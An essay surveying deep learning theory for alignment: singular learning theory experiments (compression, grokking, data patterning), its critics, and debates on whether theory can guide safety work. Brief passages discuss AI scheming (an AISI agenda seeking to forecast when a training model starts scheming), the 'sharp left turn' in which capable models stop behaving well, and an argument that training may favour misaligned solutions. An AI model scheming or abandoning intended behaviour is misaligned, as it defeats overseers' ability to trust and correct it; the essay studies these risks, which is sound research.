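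### Compressing language models

If many parameter settings near a solution work equally well, a coarse description of the solution should be enough. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that in an ideal coding scheme the cost of describing a model well enough to encode *n* examples is λ ln *n*, to leading order. A less formal argument then led them to estimate that rounding *d* parameters with a loss increase of at most ε requires about

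$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ bits per parameter}$$

For ε = 1/256, a model with λ = *d*/2 needs 4 bits per parameter and one with λ = *d*/8 needs only 1.

They tested this on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters by rounding each checkpoint more and more coarsely until its loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with higher estimated LLCs tolerated less rounding. Over a long stretch of training the relationship was linear, with an *R*² of 0.98.

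The theory predicted the linear relationship, but the test was fairly lenient. The fits excluded checkpoints outside the linear range. A loss increase of 0.5 is also very large for a formula about small ε, since the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differed by only 0.026. Other thresholds gave similar results, however. Both quantities also rose during training, so a third quantity that grows with training could produce much of the correlation. Urdshals and colleagues treat the agreement mainly as a check on their LLC estimates, which they say depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

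The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the study and employed one of its two lead authors. Urdshals and colleagues hope that better estimates will eventually show how far any method could compress a model. For now, an engineer who wants to know how much rounding a model tolerates can round it and measure the loss.

### Grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues discovered grokking in networks that learn small algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers modulo a prime *p* (keeping only the remainder after division by *p*). Several theorists later explained grokking as a delayed move from lazy training, in which the network memorizes the examples, to feature learning, in which it finds the rule. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a trained transformer did the addition using sines and cosines.

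Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, propose that the network moves from a memorizing solution with a high LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. They studied networks with one hidden layer of *K* neurons that square their inputs. Each neuron has 2*p* input weights and *p* output weights. Doubling the input weights and dividing the output weights by four changes nothing, which leaves 3*p* − 1 independent directions per neuron. For a typical generalizing solution they derived

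$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2} K (3p-1)$$

Estimates from trained networks rose linearly with both *p* and the width *K*, as the formula requires. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob had reported the linear relationship with *p* in 2023, but the one with *K* was a new prediction. Cullen and colleagues tested the linear form rather than the exact value, which they call a reference point because real solutions may use fewer distinct neurons.

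The evidence that λ falls during grokking comes from measurements. The formulas alone do not show that the generalizing solution is simpler. For *p* = 53 and *K* = 1,024, the formula above gives 80,896 for the generalizing solution, less than 1% below half the number of parameters. The formula for memorization gives at most *pK*/2, or 27,136. This value is lower because the formula holds the input weights fixed and counts only the output weights, so the two values aren't comparable.

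Those measurements covered 100 training runs with different random seeds. The estimated LLC peaked while the networks were still memorizing, then fell as test accuracy jumped, even though the estimates used only training data. The total curvature of the loss behaved similarly until test accuracy levelled off, then began to rise while the LLC kept falling. Cullen and colleagues conclude that curvature alone misses part of the complexity. However, they measured curvature by its sum over all directions, which can rise if a few directions become much sharper, even while the number of constrained directions falls.

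The theory doesn't predict when grokking happens. Its free-energy formula describes what changes as the dataset grows, but in grokking the dataset is fixed and only training time increases. Lakkapragada tried to predict the timing with a rule from chemistry, in which the waiting time depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and their waiting times were only weakly related to the change in free energy. In toy models of superposition, even the direction of the relationship depended on how he detected the transitions.

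### Patterning

Interpretability researchers look at a trained network and ask what structures it contains. Wang and Murfet consider the reverse problem, which they call patterning: choosing training data that will produce a desired structure. They first measure susceptibilities, which show how much a small increase in the weight of each training example would change some average over the posterior, such as the estimated LLC of one attention head. If the table χ holds these responses and dμ is the desired change, the smallest suitable change to the data is

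$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu$$

where χ† is a generalized inverse of the table.

Wang and Murfet first targeted the induction circuit in a language model with three million parameters. They used susceptibilities to identify the tokens most closely connected with the circuit, most of which continue a phrase repeated from earlier in the text. They predicted that giving these tokens less weight would delay or prevent the circuit's formation, and that giving them more weight would make it form sooner. They then trained four models at each of four weightings.

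At zero weight, induction heads almost never formed. At double and quadruple weight, they formed earlier and more strongly, and models with quadruple weight often had three such heads instead of the usual one or two. The prediction came before the retraining and was correct. But anyone who knew what an induction circuit does could have guessed that a model would not learn to repeat without training on repetition. The method's new contribution was finding the relevant tokens from the susceptibilities.

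A bracket-matching task was a harder test. Small transformers were trained to classify whether strings of brackets were correctly nested, but the training data contained no incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". A network could reach perfect training accuracy by checking the nesting or just by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. With the original data, networks averaged 31% accuracy on the omitted strings, because most had learned to compare the numbers.

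Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the posterior should prefer the rule with the lower LLC, according to the free-energy formula. Wang and Murfet used the susceptibilities to find examples that should raise the LLC of one rule but not the other, and made more examples of each type. They then trained 100 new networks on each modified dataset.

| Added examples | Predicted effect on LLC | Measured effect on LLC | Predicted shift | Accuracy on missing strings |
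|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets | Higher for nesting | Higher for nesting, almost unchanged for counting | Towards counting | 0.4% |
| Nearly equal numbers of each bracket | Higher for counting | Lower for both, especially nesting | Towards nesting | 49.7% |

Both shifts in behaviour went the predicted way, and in the first, all 100 networks learned to count. But the second set of examples worked for a different reason than Wang and Murfet had given. They suspect their changes to the data were too large for a theory of infinitesimal changes.

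Even so, these are SLT's clearest advance predictions about network behaviour. The task is artificial, but developers face a similar problem when a model does well on all its training data and tests yet follows a rule that fails elsewhere.

### A test in a billion-parameter model

Most earlier measurements on larger models lacked an independent account of what each part of the network did. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) first switched off or altered components of Pythia-1B to work out how it completes sequences of nested brackets, and identified a circuit of 26 components. They then compared the geometry of the loss with the effect of removing each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, at all 154 published checkpoints.

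When the total curvature of the loss around a component (the trace of the Fisher information matrix) changed between neighbouring checkpoints, the effect of removing the component usually changed in the same direction. The median correlation was 0.51 after controlling for the model's overall loss, the size of its weights and the training step. This figure is for curvature, not the LLC. Most of the correlation reflected a trend across the whole model. Comparing each component's curvature with the median removal effect of all components, instead of its own, still gave 0.50.

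An estimate closer to the LLC, which counts the constrained directions instead of adding up their curvature, was more specific to each component. Changes in this estimate had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own effect and 0.13 with the model-wide median. For the 26 components of the circuit, however, the correlation with the component's own effect was only 0.09. Those components became more important mostly through directions that were already constrained, which does not change the count.

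Ji and colleagues also calculated how much the LLC estimate adds to ordinary curvature. When the sampler stayed in the region where the model's predictions were preserved, the part beyond curvature was typically 0.032% of the estimate at one representative setting. The curvature part was half the effective number of parameters, as David MacKay defined it in 1992. The standard sampler left this region and moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. Earlier LLC estimates for large models may therefore not describe the immediate surroundings of the solution.

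At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by a sampled estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, although nobody had identified a circuit for that task. The study covers one model, which chose the correct closing bracket only 59.5% of the time.

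### Does λ explain generalization?

In the popular version of the theory, Bayesian learning favors solutions with a low λ, these solutions are simple functions, and simple functions generalize. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) objects that a solution with a low λ need not be a simple function. He describes a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials up to the fourth power, and argues that it would favor *x*⁴ over simpler curves.

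The one-parameter model (1 + *v*³)*x*⁴ also shows that a lower λ need not mean a simpler function. The model gives *x*⁴ at *v* = 0 and the zero function at *v* = −1. Raising *v* by 0.1 changes the coefficient by 0.001 in the first case and 0.271 in the second. So λ is 1/6 when *x*⁴ is the true function and 1/2 when the zero function is, even though the zero function is simpler. These values depend on how the designer parameterized the model, and Skalse criticizes SLT for explaining too little about this dependence in neural networks.

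In reply, Murfet accepted that such models exist. He explained that λ measures how hard it is to locate a function using a particular model's parameters, not how complex the function itself is. He thought SLT came close to explaining how overparameterized models can generalize at all, but agreed that it did not explain why neural networks do so on natural data. He saw its main value in explaining phase transitions and the structures that form during training. Skalse also thought it might help with grokking and double descent.

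The two therefore disagree more about emphasis than about mathematics. SLT is in much the same position as the compression bounds, which show that a network with a short description will generalize but not why training produces such a network. Skalse prefers to start from evidence that randomly chosen weights are far more likely to give simple functions than complex ones. The measure that did best in Zhang and Louis's tests rests on the same idea.

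### Finite data and exact singularities

Skalse also objects that classical theory already guarantees generalization with unlimited data. But the classical guarantees need far more examples than parameters, while λ/*n* might be small with far fewer examples, if Watanabe's formula is accurate at realistic values of *n*.

Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, doubts that these estimates measure the λ in Watanabe's theorem. For networks with many parameters, guaranteeing that the formula holds can take exponentially many examples. The theory also requires exact singularities, which any small imperfection destroys. For example, adding 10⁻⁹(*u* − *v*)² to the strip's loss of (*u* + *v*)² raises the true λ from 1/2 to 1. Yet with a million examples and parameters of ordinary size, the extra term has almost no effect, so a sampler would still give an estimate of about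 1/2. That estimate would describe learning at that scale well, but not the singularity in Watanabe's theorem.

Vaintrob gives two cases in which he thinks SLT fails. In the first, a mean-field theory of modular addition correctly predicts experiments in which each neuron's weights behave like a random draw from a fixed distribution. The free energy then comes mainly from the large number of neurons, not from any singularity. In the second, a network approximates a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. SLT works if the matrix has an exact rank, as in Lakkapragada's test. In real language models, the strengths of a matrix's components decrease gradually, with no clear cutoff, and Vaintrob finds that SLT then predicts the wrong power law.

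He still admires much of the experimental work, including the susceptibilities, but objects that these results rely on general statistical physics and would hold even if the singularities played no part. The tiny contribution beyond curvature in Pythia-1B fits that view, though it comes from a single model. In 2023, Murfet had addressed the general worry that a formula for unlimited data might not work with realistic amounts, saying that only experiments could settle it. He had been pleasantly surprised by how well the formula worked with few examples in toy models of superposition, but considered the question open for large language models.

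### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Engineers train networks by gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference. Skalse, a critic of SLT, does not count this against the theory because he thinks experiments show that gradient descent finds much the same functions as Bayesian sampling. Murfet is more worried, and told Filan that there is no rigorous justification for treating more training steps like more examples in Bayesian learning. Wang and Murfet still call this correspondence a hypothesis, and offer the success of their retraining experiments as evidence for it.

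Grokking shows that gradient descent can stay away from the solution the Bayesian posterior favours for a long time. If Cullen and colleagues are right, the posterior favours the generalizing solution throughout training, since the dataset never changes. Yet gradient descent finds the memorizing solution first and can stay there for thousands of steps. In Lakkapragada's experiment, two thirds of the networks were still there at the end of training.

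## What the record implies for choosing an alignment theory

Alignment researchers can experiment only on existing AI systems, but many of them worry mainly about future ones. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* (NickGabs, 2023) treats this as a trade-off between tractability and robustness. The more researchers assume about future systems, the more they can prove or measure, but the more likely it is that a false assumption will invalidate their conclusions.

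The "sharp left turn" is a scenario from the alignment researcher Nate Soares. In it, developers use trial and error to find a training method that makes their models behave well, but the models stop behaving well when they become much more capable. NickGabs thinks this is fairly unlikely but worth preparing for, because a catastrophe is much more likely if it happens.

### Assuming only that future AI is a neural network

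NickGabs thinks that alignment methods tested only on current language models may assume too much, and that agent foundations assumes too little. Much early work in agent foundations assumed only that a future AI would maximize the expected value of some objective. Later work took into account that no real system can do this perfectly, but still assumed little about how the system would be built.

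NickGabs takes a middle course and assumes that future systems will be neural networks. NickGabs considers this assumption safer than any high-level description of how future AI will behave, especially if powerful AI arrives soon. One reader objected that aligned networks might build successors that are not neural networks.

The assumption also lets researchers study inner alignment, the problem of making the goal a network picks up in training match the one its developers intended. The problem arises from building AI by training, so a theory of agents in general is unlikely to solve it. NickGabs concedes that the science of deep learning can't determine what goal would be good to give an AI.

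### What became of the four findings

NickGabs cited four findings as signs of progress but warned that they were only plausible hypotheses. The quantization model, in which a network learns discrete skills in order of how often they are needed, is the most relevant to the sharp left turn. NickGabs argued that if a small set of skills made up a "core of intelligence", a network would learn them early because they would be so useful, which would make a sudden jump late in training unlikely.

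This depends on how often the skills help predict ordinary text. Suppose a network needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill. It learns the skill after a million tokens if the skill helps with one token in a thousand, but only after a trillion if the skill helps with one in a billion.

Researchers still use the quantization model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts it to argue that a more expressive architecture should scale better, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to motivate a scaling law for models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model can predict the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

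*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) identifies two problems that matter more for NickGabs's argument. Researchers have to look for the quanta after training, and what they find often doesn't match any skill a person would recognize. The quantization model also usually treats skills as independent. If one skill requires several others, it could appear suddenly when the network learns the last of them, even if it would have been useful earlier. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before composite ones, and that the average loss can hide breakthroughs on particular groups of examples. The quantization model is therefore only weak evidence against late jumps.

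The second finding was the lottery ticket hypothesis. Frankle's doctoral thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gives a later, more modest version. In typical image networks, the small network can match the large one if its weights are reset to their values from early in training rather than their initial values. According to *lessons from jonathan frankle*, Frankle now considers the method hard to use in practice. NickGabs drew no specific lesson for alignment from the hypothesis.

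The third was work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent tends to reach the same functions as random sampling from the parameters that fit the data. A measure based on this idea did best in Zhang and Louis's tests, but it offers developers little help in steering a network.

The last was singular learning theory (SLT), which NickGabs hoped would help people control how a network generalizes. Wang and Murfet later did this on a small scale, with partial success, in their bracket-matching experiment. Dmitry Vaintrob, whose work NickGabs had cited, has since criticized the theory.

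### The argument from a thin record

A skeptic could turn the history of deep learning theory against NickGabs:

1. If a theory of neural networks were tractable, theorists should by now have made useful predictions with it.
2. They have made few.
3. So the theory's tractability is unproven.

The conclusion is modest, since a theory can be tractable before anyone has shown that it is. But it weakens NickGabs's argument, which relied on early progress as evidence of tractability.

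The LessWrong writer LawrenceC argued for the second premise in *Quick Paper Review* (April 2026), his review of the paper by Simon and colleagues. He wrote that theorists of this school had mostly explained things that experimenters already knew. He named hyperparameter scaling, including μP, as the notable exception, but added that people could have found such rules by experiment or with a simple toy model. Engineers had told him that academic theories of this kind did not help with large language models.

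That last point is too strong. Developers have trained large language models with μP and Muon, although much of what made both methods work came from experiments.

In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC partly retracted the verdict he had given three days earlier. Vaintrob had commented on another of LawrenceC's posts, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, with an analogy about people who fear that the Sun will destroy the Earth and have only early twentieth-century physics. They would be wrong to abandon that physics because it didn't yet explain the Sun, since a theory explains only a tiny fraction of what people observe until enough of it is in place.

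LawrenceC replied that physicists before the Second World War already knew what the Sun was made of and how it produced its energy, but that deep learning theory had nothing comparable. At best, scaling laws resembled the statistical relations astronomers had found between the mass, brightness and temperature of stars.

He changed his mind after talking more with Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni and reading more of the literature. He had remembered μP as the work of one genius, Greg Yang. He learned that Yang had built on the Google Brain group's studies of how signals pass through random networks, and he concluded that at least one tradition in the field had made cumulative progress and had its predictions confirmed in practice.

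Nobody had found a new use for the theory in those three days, so the second premise was as strong as before. But the retraction affects how much to expect from further work. A result that several groups built up over years is better evidence that more effort would produce results than one person's success, which might never be repeated. LawrenceC still thinks theorists are far from explaining why overparameterized networks generalize or which features they learn. He used to suggest SLT or computation in superposition to mathematically inclined newcomers, but now says he will probably point them to mean-field theory and Tensor Programs first.

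### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues give the fullest answer to the skeptics. They offer five lines of evidence that a theory they call learning mechanics is emerging. It would describe training through aggregate quantities such as the loss, and would aim for accurate average-case predictions rather than worst-case guarantees.

The first is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no max(0, ·) between them. In the smallest case, two equal weights *a* and *b* have to learn a pattern of strength σ through their product *s* = *ab*. With the loss ½(σ − *s*)² and very small steps, gradient descent gives

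$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(\sigma - s)$$

Learning is slow while *s* is small, then fast, then slow again as *s* approaches σ. Starting from *s* = 0.001, the network half learns a pattern of strength 2 by time 1.9 and a pattern of strength 0.5 by time 6.2. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that larger linear networks also learn their strongest patterns first, one after another. Similarly, ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complex ones.

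The second line of evidence is that infinite limits, such as the ones behind the NTK and μP, give insight into finite networks. Many theorists believe practical networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that nobody could get any other way.

The third is that simple empirical laws describe large networks. Besides scaling laws and the edge of stability, they cite neural collapse, in which a classifier's last hidden layer, by the end of training, maps all the examples of each class close to a single point, and these points are evenly spaced.

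The fourth is progress in separating the effects of hyperparameters, which they compare to the Reynolds number in fluid mechanics. An engineer can use that number to predict whether flow in a pipe will be turbulent, without solving the flow equations.

Lastly, different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language models resemble those of vision models more closely as the language models improve. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the second result depends on how researchers measure similarity. NickGabs's argument depends on something like this being true, because regularities found in current networks are useful for alignment only if they also hold in future ones.

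These five lines are better evidence that networks follow regular patterns than that theorists can predict new ones. Simon and colleagues say that theory plays little part in daily practice and that no framework can reliably predict scaling exponents in realistic settings. LawrenceC likewise thinks they make a stronger case that there will be *some* theory than that it will be broad or useful.

Simon and colleagues reply to the first premise that deep learning became successful only recently, that far more people now work on the theory, and that major sciences usually took at least several decades to develop. This is a fair defence of the field, but an awkward one for alignment. NickGabs thinks current research is most valuable if powerful AI arrives soon, and a theory that needs decades would then be too late. Simon and colleagues are more optimistic about particular problems, and list ten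 that they expect theorists to solve within a decade, including how to predict scaling exponents and how to define a feature.

They answer the objection that theory is far from explaining language models by saying that "local theories" of small parts, such as rules for scaling hyperparameters, are already useful. They also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They think breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI. LawrenceC finds this reply the weakest, mainly because he doubts that current theory is as useful as they say.

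### Useful to engineers or useful for safety

A commenter on LawrenceC's retraction said μP just keeps the activity inside a network at a stable size and seems unlikely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety. LawrenceC agreed. He had mentioned μP only because it refutes the claim that deep learning theory has had no successes. Good hyperparameters also make capable models cheaper to build, which is not obviously good for safety.

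Engineers mostly want a low loss for their money. Alignment researchers also need to distinguish between networks with the same loss, because one might behave well in new situations and another badly. A theory could help with one of these problems and not the other. For alignment, the better test of a theory is whether anyone has used it to predict or change what a network does outside its training data, rather than whether engineers changed their methods. By that test, the bracket experiment counts for more than μP, even though it involved only tiny transformers.

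Whether engineers use a theory is still informative, because training a large model is an expensive and fairly strict test of whether the theory describes real networks. A safety theory that nobody has tested at that scale could be wrong without anyone noticing.

LawrenceC also objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of finding the algorithms inside a particular network, so nobody could use it to audit one. Simon and colleagues leave that task to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. Theorists could help by working out when interpretability's assumptions hold, such as that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. Simon and colleagues also argue that governments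 will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly.

### Toy models and theories of data

Toy models of superposition may be the best example of theory that helped interpretability, and they are far simpler than anything behind μP. In the comments on his review, LawrenceC wrote that they had arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory. They led researchers to sparse autoencoders, and he says that at least one leading AI developer uses variants of these in production. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a very long list, which suits layers in superposition like those in the toy models.

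Whether this counts against deep learning theory depends partly on what counts as theory. Simon and colleagues list small solvable models first among their five lines of evidence, and they advise newcomers to value insight over technical difficulty. The toy models supplied only part of the method, since neuroscientists were already using sparse coding in the 1990s. But if the toy models belong to the theory, the part of it that has been most useful for safety so far needed little of the difficult mathematics.

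Another commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argued instead that if today's sophisticated theories of learning still have little to do with the best language models, the important complexity is probably in the data. The commenter compared this to physics, where many different substances behave like a gas, but the strength of a piece of metal can depend on the details of that piece. So far, deep learning theorists have mostly succeeded with properties that don't depend on such details. They have no principled way to calculate, for instance, that writing Ruby code is more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine. This gap matters for safety because developers can't calculate whether training a model to refuse one kind of request will affect how it handles another.

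Hoogland also thinks data matters most. The same architecture trained on different datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations. He adds that current alignment methods are ordinary training methods with different data. The reinforcement learning used for mathematics problems, for example, becomes an alignment method when the rewards reflect people's preferences.

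LawrenceC was unconvinced by the commenter's argument. The random-label experiment had already shown in 2016 that a theory of generalization must take into account what the network is trained to learn, so he did not credit the next ten years of theory with that lesson. He added that the learner matters too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, and asked why a theory of data would be useful if theories of learning had not been. Simon and colleagues think both kinds of theory are necessary.

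*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) shows what part of a theory of data might look like. It starts with Zipf's law, that a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its frequency rank. This leads to Heaps' law, that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of the text's length. With further assumptions, the information in a passage grows in a similar way, and a scaling law for the loss follows. The derivation doesn't explain why language has these properties or what sets the exponents. Like μP, it concerns the loss and does not distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one with the same loss.

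### What safety researchers want from theory

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is much closer to what alignment needs. AISI wants researchers to be able to forecast when a model in training is likely to start scheming, or which learning-rate schedule would push it towards harmful behaviour. Developers could then intervene before the model did any harm and before they had paid for the rest of the run. AISI also wants to know how quickly further fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, and whether the local learning coefficient (LLC) can predict changes in its honesty.

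These are requests, not results. AISI says that most explanations of how language models fail in unfamiliar situations are stories made up after the failures, not quantitative theories that could have predicted them. One example is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B often can't infer that B is A.

Advocates of SLT offer a more specific reason to want a theory. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that training can produce a misaligned model even when perfectly aligned behaviour would have the lowest possible loss. Suppose that the aligned solution has an LLC higher by Δλ and a loss lower by Δ*L* per example. If the smaller terms of the free-energy formula cancel, the Bayesian posterior prefers the misaligned solution as long as

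$$\frac{n}{\ln n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}$$

With Δλ = 1,000 and Δ*L* = 0.001, the misaligned solution is more probable until there are about 17 million examples. If the two solutions behave differently only in rare situations, Δ*L* might be 0.0001, and the misaligned solution would remain more probable until there were about 190 million.

The argument assumes that misaligned solutions are simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues find this plausible because human values involve many special cases, while a shortcut that works on most of the training data could need fewer effective parameters. They cite an experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues in which transformers first approached a simpler solution, with a low LLC, and later settled on one with a higher LLC. But the simpler solution generalized, while the later one relied on memorization. In grokking, networks seem to move from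 memorization to a simpler solution that generalizes. So gradient descent doesn't always find simple solutions first, and the simpler solution can be the better one.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want SLT to help with reading the structures inside a trained model and choosing data that will produce the right ones. They admit that reinforcement learning makes choosing the data harder, because the model's actions then partly determine its data.

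Some proponents of alignment theory cite the history of steam engines against the view that trial and error will be enough. Hoogland describes a boiler explosion at Norwich in 1817 that killed ten people and led to a parliamentary inquiry. The inquiry recommended wrought iron in place of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests, which he compares to guardrails and tests for dangerous capabilities in AI. Thermodynamics came decades later, so for the early years the example supports practical precautions at least as much as theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues put more weight on later machines such as nuclear reactors, which nobody could run safely without a deep knowledge of physics. They also concede that the understanding needed for safe AI may well be out of reach.

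### The comparison with agent foundations

Deep learning theory's thin record does not improve the record of agent foundations. NickGabs credits agent foundations with helping to frame the alignment problem but says it has largely failed to make progress on solving it. According to NickGabs, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the main organization behind agent foundations, partly abandoned the work for that reason. Both fields could be poor choices. Someone persuaded by the skeptical argument might prefer mechanistic interpretability or experiments on the alignment of current models.

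The comparison is also uneven because deep learning theorists have had many more chances to be publicly shown wrong. Within two years, Nagarajan and Kolter used ordinary training runs to show that the generalization bounds of 2017 could grow with more data. Few experiments could reveal the shortcomings of a theorem about an idealized agent in the same way. Deep learning theory is therefore more tractable in at least one sense, since its researchers can discover their mistakes quickly. That advantage doesn't extend to the question of what goal an AI should have, which NickGabs leaves to others.

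Despite his criticism, LawrenceC wants much more theoretical research. He asks that any approach meant to explain large parts of deep learning either start from a clear insight that theorists lacked before 2019 or produce interesting experimental results. He thinks SLT meets the first condition because its researchers recognized that older theories had ignored how many parameter settings give the same loss. Vaintrob replied that this insight is much older and generally has nothing to do with singularities.
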